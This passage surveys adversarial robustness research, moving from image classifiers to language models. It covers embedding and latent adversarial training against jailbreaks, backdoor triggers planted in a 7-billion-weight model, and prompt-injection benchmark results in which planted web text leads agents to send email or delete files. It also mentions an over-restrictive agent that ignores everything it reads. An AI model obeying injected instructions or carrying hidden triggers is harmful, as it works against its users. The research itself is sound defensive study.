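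The loss is hard to estimate at large values of q because random draws rarely include the high-loss changes that matter. Rice and colleagues start with random changes and increasingly favour those with a high loss as the exponent rises from 0 to q. Their estimate is the geometric mean of the losses along the way. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at q = 1,000, this method gave 4.991, while 500 random draws gave only 1.216. The table shows their estimates for an L-infinity ball of radius 0.03.

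| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| On random changes | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The network trained on random changes performs best at q = 1 and q = 10, and the adversarially trained one does from q = 100 upward. Which model counts as more robust therefore depends on q, and the application does not obviously determine which q to use. Robey and colleagues make this objection and prefer ρ because it can be interpreted directly.

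Even at q = 1,000, the ordinary network's loss was far below its loss under PGD, which suggests that the worst changes fill a tiny part of the ball. The gap was much smaller for flips, small rotations, rescaling and cropping, with losses of 4.889 and 5.625. Each of these changes has only a few parameters, so bad ones probably make up a larger share of the set.

Rice and colleagues also trained networks on their loss. On MNIST, the loss under PGD was 1.646 after training at q = 1,000, compared with 11.649 after ordinary training and 0.270 after adversarial training. The method was difficult to use on CIFAR-10 because of the computation it required.

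### Accidents and attackers

If 0.1% of the changes in a set cause an error, one random change causes an error 0.1% of the time. In 1,000 independent tries, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

An attacker who can follow the gradient doesn't need 1,000 tries to find a rare error and may succeed on the first. Probabilistic training has only 0.71% accuracy under PGD, which shows that making errors rare does little to stop such an attacker.

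A loss that tolerates rare errors suits accidental failures when nobody is searching for the errors, a single error is acceptable, and the assumed distribution resembles what happens in use. A camera's random sensor noise may come close to meeting these conditions. Dirt on the lens doesn't, because it changes every frame in the same way. If that change is among the 0.1% that cause errors, the system may fail for hours, even though the average error over all possible lenses is low.

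The distribution is the weakest of these assumptions, since real noise doesn't spread evenly over an L-infinity ball. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) gives a deliberately cautious estimate of the risk when the distribution is unknown.

Such a loss can also be appropriate when an attacker can only guess and has few tries. If a website bans an account after ten attempts, someone submitting random changes has about a 1% chance of success in the example. To keep that chance at 1% against an attacker with 1,000 guesses, the developer would have to reduce the share of bad changes to about one in 100,000. But if the attacker can use earlier responses to choose later guesses, as in Square Attack, the guesses are not independent and the calculation underestimates the risk.

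### Letting the model decline to answer

A classifier in the standard game always has to name a class. If it may abstain, the developer can assign a separate loss to abstaining. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.05 for abstaining. A model that accurately estimates its chance of being wrong should then abstain whenever that chance is above 5%. But neural networks are often very confident in obvious mistakes, and an attacker can look for inputs that cause these confident mistakes.

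Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, made abstention the centre of a proposed contest. Their aim was a model that never makes a confident mistake on any input, so they dropped the norm ball altogether. The task was to tell birds from bicycles, under these rules:

- The defender submits a model that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. On a private set of ordinary pictures, it may abstain on at most 20% and must get the rest right. On other inputs it may abstain as often as it likes.
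- The attacker receives the code and the trained model, and may submit any picture at all, up to ten a day.
- An attack succeeds if every human judge agrees that the picture clearly shows one of the two objects and the model names the other.
- One success breaks a defence. The first defence to survive for 90 days wins half of the prize money, and the other half goes to attackers.

Requiring all judges to agree removes the problem of invalid images. A picture halfway between a bird and a bicycle isn't counted, and the judges' decision takes precedence over any dataset label. However, people have to look at every attack.

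The contest doesn't penalize a model for abstaining under attack, but in many products abstaining has drawbacks. An upload filter can pass doubtful pictures to a moderator, and Brown and colleagues suggest that a home assistant could ask its owner to confirm a command. A self-driving car at speed may not have time to consult a person. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service could also flood it with inputs that make the model abstain.

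Before the contest, Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that change pixels and one that rotates and shifts the picture. They expected some entries to beat these attacks without being robust to others, but wanted the attacks soundly defeated before they offered prizes. The early entries included two undefended networks from Google. When abstaining on 20% of the pictures, one of them had 100.0% accuracy in its best test and 1.6% in its worst.

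The contest seems never to have opened. The project's page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, continued to describe the warm-up as under way and the contest as a later phase. A December 2025 listing of the project, Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, gives September 2020 as the date of the last change to the project's code.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a later competition that kept the unrestricted attacks, allowing large, visible changes as long as people could still recognise the picture. Its aim was to find more effective attacks, whereas Brown and colleagues had reserved half of their prize money for a defence that lasted.

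## Language models and agents, where inputs have no natural radius

Brown and colleagues needed special rules to let an attacker submit any picture they liked, but chatbot users can already type whatever they want. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, accepts text on any subject and continues it. There is no original text that the user's input must stay close to, and it isn't clear what "close" would mean.

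### Why a distance doesn't work for text

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, but the numbers are only labels, so token 500 is no more similar to token 501 than to token 9,000. An attacker can replace, add or delete a token but can't change one slightly.

Counting changed words is the closest thing text has to L0. "Send the payment to Anna today" becomes "Send the payment to Emma today" with one change, and the money goes to someone else. "Anna should get her money before midnight" shares almost no words with the original but asks for nearly the same thing. Pixel norms can also fail to match meaning, but researchers can shrink the ball until no picture in it changes class. In text, even the smallest possible change can alter the meaning. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible,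 and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with comparing a model's answers, since neither L-p norms nor edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and replacements) captures what a text means.

A better distance measure wouldn't make a perturbation ball useful for language models, for a reason that Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The right answer for an image depends on the image, so researchers had to keep the attacker's input close to the original. But a developer who wants a model never to give instructions for building a weapon wants this for every possible input, so keeping the attacker close to one prompt would serve no purpose.

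This makes the task simpler in one respect, because nobody has to work out how the right answer changes from input to input. Rando and colleagues consider this argument and reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, including answers to several questions that each look harmless. Researchers also have to decide which answers are harmful, and they mostly leave this to another language model. Many of these automatic judges classify any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which such judges were often only slightly more accurate than guessing.

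PGD doesn't carry over to language models either. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token passages, and PGD can't move between them in small steps along a gradient. Automated searches exist, but both position papers report that skilled people still find better attacks. The weakness of these searches also undermines the check that accuracy must fall to zero when the attacker has no limit. Automated attacks on language models have no such limit, yet they often fail even against undefended models, so a failed attack doesn't show whether the model is robust or the search was weak.

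### A ball around each token's vector

Researchers brought the norm ball back by moving it inside the model. Before a language model processes a token, it looks up the token's embedding, a long list of numbers that it learned in training. These numbers can change by any amount, so gradient steps work again. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, let the attacker add a vector δᵢ to the embedding of each token i, provided that

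‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every i.

They set ε at 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model.

Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ, and a safe answer y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." One training step works as follows:

1. The developer looks up the embeddings of the tokens in x.
2. The developer runs ten steps of PGD on the embeddings to make ŷ more likely, keeping each δᵢ inside its ball.
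3. With δ now fixed, the developer calculates how likely the model is to give the safe answer and the harmful one.
4. The developer also calculates the ordinary training loss on a harmless conversation, with request x′ and answer y′.
5. The developer updates the weights to reduce the total loss.

As a formula, the total is

−log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(y′ | x′),

where f(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. The first term rewards the safe answer, the second penalises the harmful one, and the third keeps the model from refusing everything. Unlike Madry and colleagues' attacker, who only wants the correct answer to become less likely, this one aims for a particular wrong answer. A second version of the method needs no harmless conversations, because its loss discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

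The main attraction of the embedding attack was that it needed less computation. An earlier method trained on real text attacks, each of which took 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes through the model. The embedding attack takes ten of each, and the whole training used at least 299 times less computation. In one comparison, an automated text attack succeeded on 40% of requests against the text-trained model and 10% against an embedding-trained one. One small model trained with the second version resisted all three text attacks in the main test. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same training without the attack, robustness didn't improve, so the embedding changes seem to matter.

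These tests used only 40 requests, so the 10% is four requests, and a model with no failures could still have a true failure rate of up to about 7%. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that their models and the text-trained one had partly learned to recognise a style. Nearly all the harmful requests in the training data were commands. The models tended to refuse commands but answer the same requests phrased as polite questions, and the text-trained model refused the harmless command "Tell me a story."

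### A ball around hidden signals

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, put the ball deeper in the network. They split the network into early layers h and later layers g, and let the attack change the signals that pass between them:

minimise the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of loss( g(h(x) + δ), y ) ].

Their reason is that many different inputs may trigger the same fault, and each can be hard to find. Hidden layers represent an input more abstractly than pixels or words do, so researchers might trigger the fault by changing those layers' activations, without having to find such an input.

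Latent training did best on images. Casper and colleagues tested ImageNet networks against 18 of Kaufmann and colleagues' unforeseen attacks, and latent training always gave the best combinations of ordinary and robust accuracy. Norm-ball training on pixels made most saved versions of the network less robust to these attacks, although Kaufmann and colleagues had found gains. For a text classifier, latent training beat embedding training by only about 1%.

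In a language model of 7 billion weights, Casper and colleagues planted hidden triggers that made the model produce nonsense, then tried to remove them by training on clean text. Latent training removed the triggers better on one dataset, and embedding training did so on the other. In some runs, both methods made the model respond more strongly to its triggers. The researchers did not try to make the model comply with harmful requests.

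Later work has kept the inner ball but often adds to it. *MixAT* (2025) combines embedding attacks with text attacks in training. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses the same L2 limit on each token. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes 2025 work by Fu and colleagues that instead limits the length of the text an attacker may append. They found theoretical and practical evidence that adversarial training protects against attacks whose length grows with the square of the length used in training.

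### Whether the inner ball matches an attacker

Someone who uses a chatbot through a website can send it text but can't edit its embeddings, and *MixAT* notes that an altered embedding doesn't generally correspond to any token. Xhonneux and colleagues used a radius so small that the ball around a token's embedding will usually contain no other token. Two random vectors of the same length, in a space with thousands of dimensions, are about 1.4 times that length apart, which is 14 to 28 times this radius, although real embeddings aren't random. Text that an attacker appends isn't in the ball either, because the ball only covers changes to the tokens already there.

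The ball therefore contains few, if any, texts that a real attacker can send besides the unaltered request. As with pixel balls, a failure inside the ball does not necessarily expose the model to any text attack, and even a proof of robustness there would guarantee almost nothing about other texts.

A person who has downloaded the model can edit its embeddings, but has no reason to keep the edits within ε and could also retrain the model to comply. Casper and colleagues say they don't have in mind an attacker who can access the internal signals, and they admit that the radius is hard to interpret or choose in a principled way. Schwinn and colleagues likewise regard attacks on internal signals mostly as a development tool.

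The case for the inner ball is therefore purely empirical. Among a few versions of one small model, Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under one text attack. If that holds for other models, developers can use embedding attacks to predict the results of a text search that takes far more compute. But the embedding loss didn't reveal the problem with polite requests, which the researchers discovered by chatting with the models.

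### Two readings of the norm-ball years

The two position papers from 2025 agree that research on language models lacks clear problems, but they explain the earlier disappointments differently.

Rando and colleagues point out that the norm-ball problem remains largely unsolved after ten years, even though it had a definite goal, a numerical limit, and automated attacks that outperformed people. They examine six research areas for language models and find the attacker hard to bound in all of them except determining whether a given text was in the training data. They argue that if researchers can't make progress on small formal problems, there is little hope for vague ones. They want each paper to state whether it demonstrates a real danger or aims at scientific understanding, and they recommend formal sub-problems for papers that aim at understanding.

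They also call robustness in the norm ball a necessary but not sufficient condition for security. For pixels, it is necessary only where a real attacker can make every change in the ball. A toy problem for text would have to meet the same condition, and the embedding ball does not, because it includes changes a real attacker cannot make.

Schwinn and colleagues put more of the blame on researchers, who chased better scores without testing them properly. They think the constraints themselves were useful, calling norm limits "tractable but incomplete". They propose several ways to make work on language models as easy to check:

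- Test narrow behaviours that software can detect, such as using a slur on request, instead of harm in general.
- Judge an attack by a number it is meant to raise, such as the probability of a particular answer, so that no second model has to act as judge.
- Use open models that don't change between tests, with public leaderboards.

One of their examples would also fix the broken check on failed attacks. A developer trains a model to keep a key secret unless it receives a specific hidden input. Everyone then knows that a successful input exists, so an attack that doesn't find one has failed because its search was too weak.

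Both inner-ball papers share authors with this proposal, so it comes partly from people who had worked with a simplified problem. They list the main objection, that defences which did well in the norm ball failed against colour changes, weather and patches. A test of the model alone would also miss a deployed chatbot's input and output filters and its operator's monitoring for suspicious users. Schwinn and colleagues add that such text filters work better than the detectors once proposed for altered images. The hidden key therefore seems more useful for comparing attacks than for certifying defences. Comparing attacks is still worthwhile because a stronger search would make every defence's score more believable.

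Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see barely any improvement in the worst case. Figures published in 2026 make it possible to examine this distinction for one kind of attack.

### Injected instructions

An AI agent is a language model that can act, for example by browsing the web, sending email or running code. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, to make it do something its user didn't ask for. The success of an injection is easier to judge than harm in general, because a test can check whether the agent did what the planted instructions said, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

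The attacker can write anything on the web page but does not control the user's request or the developer's instructions. The tests limit where the attacker's text can appear and how many attempts the attacker gets, instead of setting a radius.

Gray Swan, a security firm, runs a widely used benchmark of this kind. Its attacks come from a fixed collection, so the attacker can't adapt to the model under test. Developers publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures from the card that Anthropic published in July 2026. They show how often at least one attack succeeded:

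| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% |

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score differs by seven points between the two cards, probably because the attacks differ. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks, while TechFeed gives 1,130 for Anthropic's version, which TechFeed describes as a joint project with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. OpenAI also notes that it may test later versions of older models. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are therefore not directly comparable.

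### What an attempt measures

According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single prompt injection attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The measured rate of at least one success was 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, those rates would be 38% and 99%.

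The likely reason is that some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose the model never fails in half of them and fails on 10% of attempts in the other half. A single attempt then succeeds 5% of the time on average, but even 100 attempts per situation succeed in only about half of the situations. A low success rate for single attempts can therefore mean that a model is slightly weak in every situation or very weak in a few, and an attacker who can choose the situation would prefer the second.

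The rate for one attempt is an average over attacks. The rate for k attempts moves towards the worst case as k grows, as Rice and colleagues' loss does when q grows. Fixing the number of attempts at fifteen, much like fixing the radius at 8/255, makes scores comparable, but a real attacker may get one try or thousands.

Other tests use different limits. The next table combines OpenAI's figures with figures from Anthropic's cards that VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported.

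| Model and task | Limit on the attacker | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding tasks | 200 attempts, safeguards off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, using a computer through its screen | 1 attempt, safeguards off | 17.8% |
| The same | 200 attempts, safeguards off | 78.6% |
| The same | 200 attempts, safeguards on | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browsing in 129 test environments | Adapts to the model's responses; rate per attempt, before safeguards | 31.5% |
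| Opus 5, browsing in 129 test scenarios | Planted text only | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, material from third parties | Automated attacker; rate per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, material from third parties | Automated attacker; rate per attempt | 0.21% |

Whether an attack succeeds depends on the task as well as the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in the coding tasks, but succeeded in most cases when the model worked through a screen and the attacker had 200 attempts.

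Adaptation seems to matter even more. A single attempt against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time with Gray Swan's fixed attacks and 31.5% of the time in a browser, where the attacker adjusted to the model's behaviour. The tasks and safeguards differed, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. But adaptive attacks also broke image defences that had withstood the standard ones.

Opus 5's 0% failure rate is a large improvement on Opus 4.8's 31.5%, though the comparison may be uneven because the 31.5% was measured without safeguards. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of browsing tasks, observing no failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

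OpenAI's own test raises another problem familiar from norm-ball research, where networks did best against the attack they had trained on. The test uses GPT-Red, a model that writes attacks, and OpenAI also trained Astra to resist GPT-Red, which is adversarial training on text without a norm ball. Astra's failure rate was 18 times lower than Sol's in that test, but only about three times lower on Gray Swan's attacks, which other people collected. The two tests count attempts differently, which may explain some of the gap. For harmful requests typed by users, OpenAI takes the useful precaution of having half of the test prompts written by an attacker it kept out of training.

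None of these scores has a long history yet. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them, and TechFeed reports that Anthropic replaced an earlier benchmark for the same reason. VentureBeat compared system cards in 2026 and found no such rate in Google's or Meta's.

A low attack success rate should also be reported with a measure of the agent's usefulness. An agent that ignores everything it reads would resist every injected instruction, but it couldn't follow a recipe from a web page when its user asked it to. This resembles an invariance error, because the agent's behavior stays the same when it should change. OpenAI's training aims to preserve legitimate work, but an attack success rate doesn't measure whether it does.

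The rates also don't measure the odds of a real break-in, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions, because they count attempts in test environments. If Astra's rate of 0.21% held outside the tests, an attacker who planted one instruction that 1,000 agents read would mislead about two of them.
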